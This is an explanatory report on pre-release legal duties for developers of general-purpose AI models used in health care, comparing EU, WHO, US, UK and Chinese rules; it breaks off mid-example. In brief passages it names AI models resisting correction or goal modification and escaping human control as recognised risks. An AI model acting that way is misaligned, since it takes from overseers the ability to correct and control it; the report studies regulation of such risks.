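# Pre-Release Duties for Developers of General-Purpose AI Models Used in Health Care

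## What duties before release are and where the idea came from

A pre-release duty is a legal obligation that a company must meet before it makes a product available to others. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long had to gather evidence and have it checked before they can sell a product. Since 2023, lawmakers and health bodies have proposed similar duties for companies that train general-purpose AI models, because patients ask those models health questions and software firms build clinical tools on them. Under the proposals, the models should be predictable, interpretable, correctable and safe.

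### Foundation models and how they reach patients

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a wide range of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act defined it as a model "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output". The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term "large multi-modal model" for much the same thing, and includes text-only chatbot models in it.

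These models differ from earlier medical AI in their generality. By the time of the WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. A foundation model can perform tasks that its developer never trained it for. A model that drafts sales emails may also explain biopsy reports, even if its developer didn't plan for that use.

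A general-purpose model reaches patients by two routes. On the direct route, a person types symptoms into a chatbot, with no health organisation in between. On the indirect route, the model is part of a product that a hospital or clinic has bought, such as software that drafts visit notes or suggests diagnoses. The firm that builds the product usually accesses the model through a programming interface. It may train the model further on its own data, build it into a larger software system, or add plug-ins that filter and arrange the output.

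So there is a chain of three roles, and the two founding texts name them differently:

| Role | What it does | Word in the Parliament's draft | Word in the WHO guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Trains and releases the foundation model | Provider of a foundation model | Developer |
| Product maker | Builds a health product on the model and markets it | Provider of an AI system, or downstream provider | Provider |
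| Deployer | Puts the product to use | Deployer | Deployer |

The word "provider" can mean the company that trained the model in the EU text, but in the WHO text it means the company that built something on top of the model. Copying a clause from one text into the other without changing that word moves the duty to a different company.

One organisation can also hold several roles, which the WHO calls vertical integration. It gives the example of a company or national health system that gathers the data, trains the model, adapts it and offers the finished application to users. The WHO's list of model developers includes universities, public-private consortiums and national health systems, so a developer need not be a large technology company. Deployers range from health ministries to individual clinicians.

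Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that researchers increasingly describe the whole arrangement as an "algorithmic supply chain". The comparison with physical supply chains is useful up to a point, but a model, unlike a bolt fitted into an aircraft, can change when it is built into a product. Its behaviour can depend on the product maker's standing instructions, safety filters, or decision to run a compressed copy of the model to save money. The developer's tests therefore cover something that may differ from what the patient uses, and any duties the developer has before release must account for that.

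### Premarket review and intended use

In premarket review, a regulator, or a body that a regulator appoints, examines a product before the maker may sell it. In the United States, the FDA does this for medical devices. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies examine the riskier devices, and their independence is a standing worry. One of the Parliament's 2023 amendments would have barred their staff from assessing a company's AI system if they had done other work for that company on the same matter in the previous twelve months. The WHO wants a medical device or pharmaceutical agency, or a new agency if a government prefers, to assess and approve foundation models in health care before use, with the burden of proof on developers and product makers. It also concedes that in low- and middle-income countries the agencies are already short of resources and overwhelmed by pharmaceutical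 regulation.

Intended use is the purpose for which a maker offers a product, and it largely determines whether medical device law applies. An app sold to check photographs of moles for skin cancer is very likely a medical device. A general assistant that gives the same answer about the same photograph may not be, because its maker never offered it for that purpose. The WHO describes a grey zone between clinical and "wellness" applications, where it sees significant risks. It wants governments to set common standards for these products and keep those that fail the standards from reaching the public.

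Together, these two concepts explain why anyone proposed a separate duty. Premarket review of a medical device starts from its medical purpose, so a developer that declares none may never come before a device regulator, even if many people ask its model about chest pain. By contrast, the WHO's recommendation on ethics certification or training for programmers covers any model that "shall or could be used" in health care, including uses that a developer can foresee but has never advertised. According to the WHO, a developer can show that it wants to stay out of health care by refusing to license the model to makers of health applications, blocking medical questions, or attaching a clear warning and sending the user to a suitable service. A developer that does none of these takes on specific responsibilities.

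### Article 28b of the Parliament's draft

The list of requirements comes from the European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal had no article on the duties of foundation model developers. The Parliament wrote one, Article 28b, and adopted it on 14 June 2023 along with several hundred other amendments. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The amended text was a negotiating position, and the file went back to committee for talks with the other EU institutions.

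The first paragraph of the article required a developer to make sure that its model met the requirements "prior to making it available on the market or putting it into service". This duty applied whether the model was standalone, built into a product, offered as an online service or released under an open-source licence. Elsewhere the draft exempted many open-source AI components, but it expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption.

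The second paragraph sets out seven duties, in the text on EUR-Lex:

- (a) identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks, with health at the head of the list, and document the risks that remain;
- (b) use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases;
- (c) design and develop the model to reach a set of outcome levels;
- (d) reduce energy use and waste, once standards for this exist;
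- (e) write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that product makers can meet their own obligations;
- (f) run a quality management system;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

Developers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. If a product maker built the model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28(2) (also in the copy of the amendments headed *AI act*) required the developer to hand over documentation and provide technical access or other help.

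Point (c) is the source of the requirements that the WHO later took up. The draft required a model to reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life cycle. Developers had to assess these levels with appropriate methods, such as model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis, and extensive testing while conceiving, designing and building the model.

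Article 28b did not define these terms, so the definitions here are working ones. Predictability is how well people can forecast a model's behaviour in use, including its errors, from evidence gathered before release. Interpretability is how far people can find out why a model gave a particular output. Corrigibility is how far the people responsible for a model can stop, correct, roll back or change it without the model resisting. In a duty framed around outcomes, safety means a result the developer must achieve, such as keeping the rate of severe harm at or below a set limit, and following a procedure would not be enough.

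Point (c) requires compliance before release, yet the levels have to hold for the model's whole life, which will include uses and product makers that do not exist on release day. No test can guarantee this. Evidence from before release can only support a forecast, which the developer then has to keep checking. The Parliament recognised this problem in a neighbouring passage about high-risk systems, where it wrote that declared performance metrics "cannot be considered proof of future levels" and asked for methods to keep performance consistent during use. It did not include a similar caution in Article 28b.

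Outside experts appear after the words "such as", as one example of an appropriate method, so a developer could have argued that thorough in-house testing was appropriate too. A drafter who wants independent evaluation has to make it a separate obligation.

The Act already had rules for high-risk systems built on foundation models, but the Parliament wanted duties for the models themselves. It gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory passages ahead of the articles. One foundation model can end up in "countless downstream" systems, and the companies that build those systems lack control over how the developer made the model. The Parliament saw a power imbalance between these companies and the developer, and wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". It added in the same recital that the new duties did not amount to classing foundation models as high-risk,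 so it was after a middle tier with some obligations, but not the full set for a high-risk system.

Article 28b did not become law in that form. The final Act, which the European Parliament adopted by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, regulates general-purpose models through a different set of obligations.

### The WHO guidance of January 2024

By then the list had already appeared in health policy. On 18 January 2024 the WHO published its guidance on large multi-modal models, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and health care providers, according to *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024), a news release reposted by the health information forum HIFA. The guidance is not binding and is meant to help the WHO's member states write their own policies.

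Section 4.3 covers what governments can do while a developer is still designing and building a model. Under the heading of design and development standards, the WHO writes that governments "could require" developers to ensure that a model achieves certain outcomes throughout its life cycle. These could include "the predictability of the model and its interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". The WHO takes this wording almost word for word from the Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, which it cites as reference 134.

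The WHO words this advice more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of section 4.3, governments "could" require the outcomes. In the recommendations at the end of the chapter, they "should" require developers to ensure "certain outcomes", though the named qualities are still introduced with "could include". A summary chart near the front reads "Mandate outcomes" and lists all five qualities in brackets. The recommendation is the fairest version to rely on. In it, the WHO advises governments to impose outcome duties on developers and offers the five qualities as candidates for what those duties should cover.

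The WHO left out parts of the Parliament's text. Its list omits "performance", though the WHO separately recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks "with the necessary accuracy and reliability". The WHO also dropped the phrase "appropriate levels", which was the only indication that a model can have these qualities to different degrees, and the sentence about methods of assessment.

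The list had some precedent in the WHO's earlier thinking. The six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health included transparency, "explainability" and intelligibility, which overlap with interpretability. The guidance also asked designers to be able to predict and understand "potential secondary outcomes". The 2024 text repeats this request and adds two techniques. One is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its model has failed and works backwards to the cause. The other is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour in realistic conditions. Both help a developer find failures, but neither sets a limit on how many are acceptable. Corrigibility is not named in the six principles and seems to have come in with the Parliament's list.

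The WHO proposed the outcome requirements alongside several other measures. In target product profiles, a government or agency would describe the characteristics it wants from health models. Pre-certification programmes would push developers to find and avoid ethical risks early. The WHO also proposed audits of the first stages of development and early registration of algorithms meant for health care, partly so that negative results become public. In practice, the outcome requirements depend on these measures, since a regulator needs some way to examine the development process before it can judge the result.

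The WHO promised in 2024 to update the guidance as the technology and its uses changed, but there is no sign that it has done so. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* page still listed the guidance among its current documents in May 2026. The models described in the guidance are now several generations old (the introduction cites the early growth of ChatGPT). The outcome requirements, however, name no model or technique and are less dated than the examples around them.

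### The missing definitions and thresholds

Neither Article 28b nor the WHO's section 4.3 defines predictability, interpretability or corrigibility, and neither sets a threshold for any of the qualities it lists. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures the user in 2 of every 1,000 conversations about chest pain. Its developer may consider that an appropriate level of safety, perhaps because an earlier model did worse, while a regulator may consider it intolerable. Neither text provides a way to resolve the disagreement or specifies whether to calculate the rate over all conversations or only those in which the patient was in real danger.

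The word "appropriate" is especially hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Article 15 of the same draft, on high-risk systems, also required an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity, but "in the light of their intended purpose", as the copy headed *AI act* shows. A reader can judge the level against that purpose. A sepsis alarm, for example, has to be accurate enough to serve as a sepsis alarm. Article 28b has no such phrase, and could hardly have had one, because a foundation model has no single purpose. A drafter who wants to use "appropriate" for health care has to supply purposes to judge against, most likely by naming the health uses that a developer must assume will happen.

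The draft's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems offer some starting points for definitions. Under Article 14, overseers had to be able to interrupt such a system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", except where stopping it would increase the risk. That is far more concrete than "corrigibility", and the exception suits medicine well, because a tool that shuts down in the middle of a drug calculation can itself cause harm. The same article called for overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to spot anomalies. This is close to one practical meaning of interpretability, although understanding the system as a whole would not explain any single answer.

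The Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, left the missing detail to the European standards organisations and the Commission. Within two months of the Act's entry into force, the Commission would have had to ask those organisations for standards covering every requirement in the Act. A developer whose model conformed to a published standard would have been presumed to meet the matching part of Article 28b. If the standards organisations refused the work, delayed unduly or produced something inadequate, the Commission could have written common specifications itself. Until standards or specifications existed, developers would have had to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The EU usually regulates products this way, and the approach is reasonable where engineers already agree on how to measure the property in question, but in 2023 they had no agreed way to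 measure corrigibility.

Because the article never took effect, its standards were never set, and a drafter today can reuse its terms but has no figures to go with them. The WHO's nearest substitute is the target product profile. A health ministry that buys AI tools could put figures into one, such as a maximum error rate for a named task, and hold suppliers to them through its purchasing contracts. This would need no new statute, but it would cover only the models that a government pays for, and not a chatbot that a patient uses alone at home.

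## What the law already requires of model developers

As of December 2026, no law in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom requires developers to show that a general-purpose model is safe for patients before they release it. The EU requires nearly every developer to provide documents, and requires developers of the largest models to manage certain risks. US device law normally doesn't cover general chatbots, and state laws cover a few parts of what it leaves out. Of the four, only China has an authority that examines public chatbots before launch, mainly for content that the state considers harmful.

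### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 56 of the final AI Act set out the duties of model developers, replacing Article 28b of the Parliament's draft. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 sets the basic duties. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires developers to write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. They must also give product makers information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release.

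The authorities get the technical documentation only when they ask for it, so a developer can release a model without any official having read its documentation.

Developers must give product makers a shorter file than the one they prepare for the authorities. The European Union's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* (2024) lists its minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the acceptable use policies, the release date, and technical details such as the model's architecture, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation results are in the file for the authorities, so a company building a symptom checker would learn how long a question the model accepts, but not necessarily how often the model misses a heart attack. The company's best basis for requesting similar results is the broader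 requirement in Article 53 that the information give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

Open-source developers do not have to provide either file if they publish the model's weights and architecture, unless the model poses systemic risk. Hospitals have good reason to like such models because they can run them on their own machines and keep patient data on site. The makers of products built on these models for hospitals may therefore have the weakest claim to information about them.

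Systemic risk is the Act's higher tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model itself. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 then requires it to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming);
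- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for these models;
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

Training compute is a poor indicator of medical risk. A small model tuned to sound like a doctor could badly mislead patients while staying far below the compute threshold.

### What survived from the 2023 draft

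Of the four outcome requirements, only safety survived as a duty on model developers, and in a much reduced form. The draft wanted every foundation model to reach an appropriate level of safety. The Act asks only the developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks, and sets no level that they must reach. (Cybersecurity, the draft's neighbouring requirement, came through in better shape, though also only for systemic-risk models.)

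Articles 53 and 55 contain no duty on predictability or corrigibility. A developer must document its test results but need not show that they predict how the model will behave in use. The closest duty to interpretability is the information file for product makers, which describes the model in general but does not explain individual answers.

All three have similar requirements in the rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, Article 14 keeps the stop button from the draft, and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals list "unpredictable model behaviour" and a lack of transparency among the risks that these rules address. The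 ideas are therefore still in the Act, but the duties normally fall on the product maker.

### The Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models.

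Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission another adequate means of doing so.

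The safety chapter is the closest thing in EU law to a pre-release file on a model's behaviour. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will judge risks and which it will accept. Before placing each model on the market, it prepares a report for the AI Office with its evaluations and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. It touches on corrigibility by listing harmful resistance to having its goals modified among the tendencies of a model that can give rise to systemic risk. But the signatory sets its own limits and does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

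Signing the Code does not settle whether a developer complies with the law, because the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. A developer that wants a legal presumption of compliance will have to wait for a harmonised European standard.

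The AI Office could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026. According to a law firm's client alert, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office has also opened a channel for product makers to report developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A product maker that never received its Annex XII file can now use this channel, but it may be reluctant to report a supplier it depends on.

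Since the same date, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users they are dealing with an AI. For a developer that offers its own chatbot, this is one of the few duties that a patient will see.

### Whether patient harm is a systemic risk

The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room for argument. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health.

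If a popular chatbot gave dangerous dosing advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and Europeans held 50 million conversations with it about medicines each year, it would give 500 dangerous answers a year. A lawyer could fairly call this a public health effect that spreads at scale. It is harder to show that the harm is "specific" to advanced capabilities, because weak models also give bad medical advice, and probably more of it.

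The Commission has not adopted the broader reading. Its August 2026 notice on enforcement gives these examples of systemic risk: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, manipulation that harms people, and damage to fundamental rights. Signatories to the Code must cover the first four. They must also look for other systemic risks, including in public health, so a signatory could add patient harm to its own list, but nothing clearly obliges it to. A drafter who wants ordinary clinical error covered should name it, because the current definition does not reliably include it.

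Incident reporting is a partial exception. The Act counts a person's death or serious harm to health among serious incidents, and the Code gives signatories ten days to submit an initial report when a model has been involved in a death. The AI Office could therefore learn of a fatal answer even if the developer had never assessed medical error as a systemic risk, but only after the death had occurred.

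### When a company gives the model a medical purpose

The heavier duties begin when someone offers the model for a medical use. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a purpose that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

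Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, compare two example products built on the same language model. The first drafts discharge letters from clinicians' input. It has no medical purpose in the legal sense, so it faces mainly data protection law and the AI Act's transparency rules. The second asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care. It is very likely a medical device, which makes it high-risk, and whoever gave the model that purpose has to supply representative data, clinical evidence, human oversight and monitoring.

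A device counts as high-risk under this route only if device law requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment usually meets this condition because it starts in class IIa, the lowest class that normally requires a notified body. It moves to a higher class if a mistake could cause death or a serious deterioration in health.

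Whether a product has a medical purpose can be disputed. One reading relies on what the maker declares, which is easy to apply but also easy to abuse, since a disclaimer may be enough to avoid being classed as medical. Khan and Saeed prefer a functional reading that also considers how the software foreseeably influences decisions about an individual patient. They apply this to clinical software and do not extend it to general chatbots. It seems to fit a chatbot fairly well when a patient types in her symptoms and acts on the reply, but EU case law still treats intended purpose as the decisive test, and a developer has good grounds to rely on that.

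The new provider needs help from the company that trained the model, and the Omnibus rewrote the rules on this, which now impose two separate duties. First, when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Second, when a company supplies a model as a component of a high-risk product, the two companies must set out in a written agreement the information, access and assistance that the product maker needs. The Omnibus added AI models to this second provision by name and gave it no such exemption. Open-source developers are not exempt from it either, so one that owes a product maker nothing under Article 53 may still have to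 make an agreement with that product maker under Article 25. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines.

This improves on Annex XII because makers of clinical software need to know about failure modes. Khan and Saeed warn, however, that a developer outside the EU may not provide the documentation, and a small product maker may have no contractual means of forcing it to. They advise buyers to make the documentation a condition of purchase.

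### The postponement to August 2028

The duties for high-risk medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing emergency calls, apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. The amended text does not specify which date governs a product in both groups, so its maker would be wise to plan for the earlier one.

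Article 25 is in the same part of the Act as the other high-risk duties, so its new rules on help from developers do not apply until 2028 either. Until then, the AI Act entitles a device maker only to what Article 53 and Annex XII require model developers to provide, though the device maker can negotiate for more.

Two transitional rules extend the timetable further. A maker that lawfully sold a type of device before the date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the maker significantly changes the design. Swapping the foundation model inside a device for a newer one might well count as a significant change, so makers will have a reason to put off such upgrades. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This may include products for public hospitals, depending on how each country classes them.

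The Commission could also narrow what the duties require. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which high-risk requirements it will limit where device law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the developer's duty to help product makers, but the Omnibus forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection.

In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, that would go further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery by moving it to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the sector's own law has to take over the high-risk requirements. Medical devices stayed in Section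 A, and Khan and Saeed, writing in September 2026, still treat the existing device regulations and the AI Act as applying side by side. If devices moved to Section B, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would remain because they attach to the model, but device makers would lose their claims under Article 25 unless the new device law recreated them.

Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises a chatbot when the same company or group develops both the chatbot and its underlying model. Medical devices are an exception and stay with national authorities, so a developer that sells a general assistant and a medical version of it would have two supervisors for one model.

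### US device law and the general chatbot

U.S. federal law has no counterpart to Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act. Pre-release duties arise mainly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The FDA determines that intent from labels, advertising, statements by the company and its representatives, and the circumstances in which the company sells the product.

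A general assistant therefore falls outside device law unless its maker advertises it for a medical use such as diagnosing anaemia. This rule keeps the FDA from having to license every general tool that someone might use for medicine, such as a search engine or a kitchen scale. It works less well when the unadvertised use is very common and the tool answers like a doctor. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots remain outside the agency's purview.

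In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health care professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The last condition gives makers an unusual incentive to explain that basis well, because doing so can let a product avoid premarket review altogether. The third condition rules out software that advises patients, so a patient-facing chatbot can stay outside device law only because of its intended use or the policy on wellness products.

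The FDA issued looser versions of its decision-support and general-wellness guidance in January 2026. Under the earlier decision-support guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was likely to count as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance, which covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle, now leaves more room for wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided the maker does not offer them for diagnosis or treatment. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA's treatment of software that does count as a device has not changed. Neither guidance document places any duty on the developer of the underlying model.

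Companies have designed their products around these boundaries. Levy Friedman described most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many firms sticking to administrative work until the agency clarifies what it wants. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. A few firms are instead in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets them collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

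### How many cleared devices use a foundation model

*Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), published on 1 May 2026 by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts two cleared devices whose public summaries name a foundation model. Both are Aidoc tools that flag urgent findings on CT scans, and the FDA cleared them in January and February 2026. Because Aidoc built the underlying model itself, these clearances don't show how a regulator would handle a device built on another developer's general-purpose model.

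Innolitics' count of 14 devices is too high. Four of the other 12 disclose a transformer or self-supervised training, which are common in foundation models but don't prove that a device uses one. For the remaining eight, Innolitics infers a foundation model from press releases, research papers or the range of things the product can detect. One of these is Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021. Innolitics itself says the product runs on an older design than Paige's foundation model.

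Two is probably too low, though, because a maker doesn't have to use the phrase. Aidoc announced that a rib fracture tool cleared in December 2024 was based on its foundation model, but the public summary mentions only "deep learning". Innolitics thinks makers choose familiar words on purpose, to make a device look like the older ones it has to be compared with. Nobody can tell from the public summaries how many cleared devices are based on foundation models.

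The figure for generative AI is more certain. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The Aidoc clearances fit with this, since those tools flag scans rather than compose answers. A handful of generative tools have breakthrough designation, which speeds up contact with the agency but does not permit sale. Diabetes care shows the same gap. The FDA authorised the field's first autonomous diagnostic AI, for eye disease, in 2018, but Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, found no regulatory precedent for an autonomous foundation model. Their review was not systematic, so they may have missed one.

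### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law on frontier models. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, but its main duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and applies from 1 January 2027.

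Neither law was written with patients in mind. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad advice to 500 people in separate conversations would not meet this definition.

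The state laws on health chatbots are narrower and more concrete. California's AB 489 forbids developers and deployers from using terms or design features that suggest an AI holds a health care licence. Another California law, SB 243, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content on suicide and self-harm, so the protocol is a condition of release. Illinois bans AI from providing therapy but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative support. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

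Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to an outcome requirement. Suppliers have a defence in certain professional-licensing cases if they have adopted a detailed safety policy and filed it with the state. Under that policy, the supplier must test the chatbot before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist. The policy is optional and the state doesn't prescribe how to measure the risk, but drafters could use the comparison with human therapy to define "safe".

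The federal government has tried to override such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to prepare legislation that would override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and only Congress or a court can displace one. Until that happens, developers have to comply, but it would be risky to base a long-term compliance plan on any single state's law.

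### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on general-purpose models. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices by intended purpose, so general chatbots are treated as they are in the United States. The agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is.

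New UK rules are coming, but they are aimed at devices. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government news release. In its strategy to 2030, the MHRA promises an adaptive framework for AI as a medical device, a new centre for AI and digital health, and more reliance on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA. The agency is already trying this approach in its AI Airlock, a sandbox where makers can test AI devices under supervision.

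None of this binds a model developer yet, because accepting a recommendation does not change the law. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported from a conference in Boston that officials from both countries were still discussing in late October how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI. If the UK comes to rely on FDA decisions, any gap in the American rules could carry over to the UK.

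### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities. In practice this covers public chatbots in general, and the company must complete the process before launch. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a model that only hospital staff use may fall outside them.

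The assessment relies on a technical standard that sets numerical test requirements, which none of the Western texts do. Under the version issued by a national standards committee in 2024, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those drawn. The company must also check that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A full national standard followed in 2025.

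Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, but one group covers inaccurate and unreliable answers in services with higher safety needs. The standard lists medical information and psychological counselling as examples of these services. No other general pre-release test in the four jurisdictions mentions health advice. The test is a very weak measure of patient safety, since a model could pass with one unacceptable answer in ten and the company can do the testing itself. But it shows that a regulator can set pass marks for a general-purpose model, including one for excessive refusal.

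Medical products in China also need approval from the device regulator. China's rules on online care forbid using AI to replace a doctor in a consultation or to generate prescriptions automatically.

### The four jurisdictions compared

| Law | What the model developer must do before release | Official review before release | Harm to individual patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Write technical documentation, inform product makers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a training summary; open-source models are largely exempt from the first two | None | Not covered |
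| EU, models with systemic risk | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks and secure the model | No approval; Code signatories send the AI Office a report | Arguable under "public health", but not among the Commission's examples |
| EU, developer that sells its own medical device | Meet device law now, and the high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | Notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Covered |
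| US, federal device law | Nothing, if the model has no medical intended use | None, unless the company offers a device | Covered only for devices |
| California and New York, frontier models | Publish a risk framework and a report on each new model; New York from 1 January 2027 | None | Not covered; only catastrophic incidents count |
| US states, health and companion chatbots | Varies: no implied medical licence, a self-harm protocol, or no AI therapy at all | None; Utah offers a legal defence to suppliers that file a policy | Partly covered, mostly in mental health |
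| UK | Nothing, if the model has no medical purpose | None, unless the company offers a device | Covered only for devices |
| China, public generative AI services | Complete a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities | Yes | Partly covered, through test questions on medical information |

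## Deciding who owes the duty: the model developer or the product maker

Anyone who drafts a pre-release duty first has to decide which company will owe it. Existing law, including Article 25 of the AI Act and the American rules on intended use, mostly puts the heavy duties on the company that offers the model for a medical use. But that company may lack the information it needs to comply, and nobody owes the duty if no company declares a medical purpose.

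### An example: the triage assistant

Suppose a small software company sells a triage assistant to a group of hospitals. A patient types in her symptoms and answers a few follow-up questions, and the assistant tells her to call an ambulance, see a doctor the same day, book an ordinary appointment or look after herself at home. It handles 10,000 conversations a day. The software company pays another company for access to the general-purpose language model behind the assistant, and adds its own instructions, a library of clinical guidelines and a filter that checks each answer.

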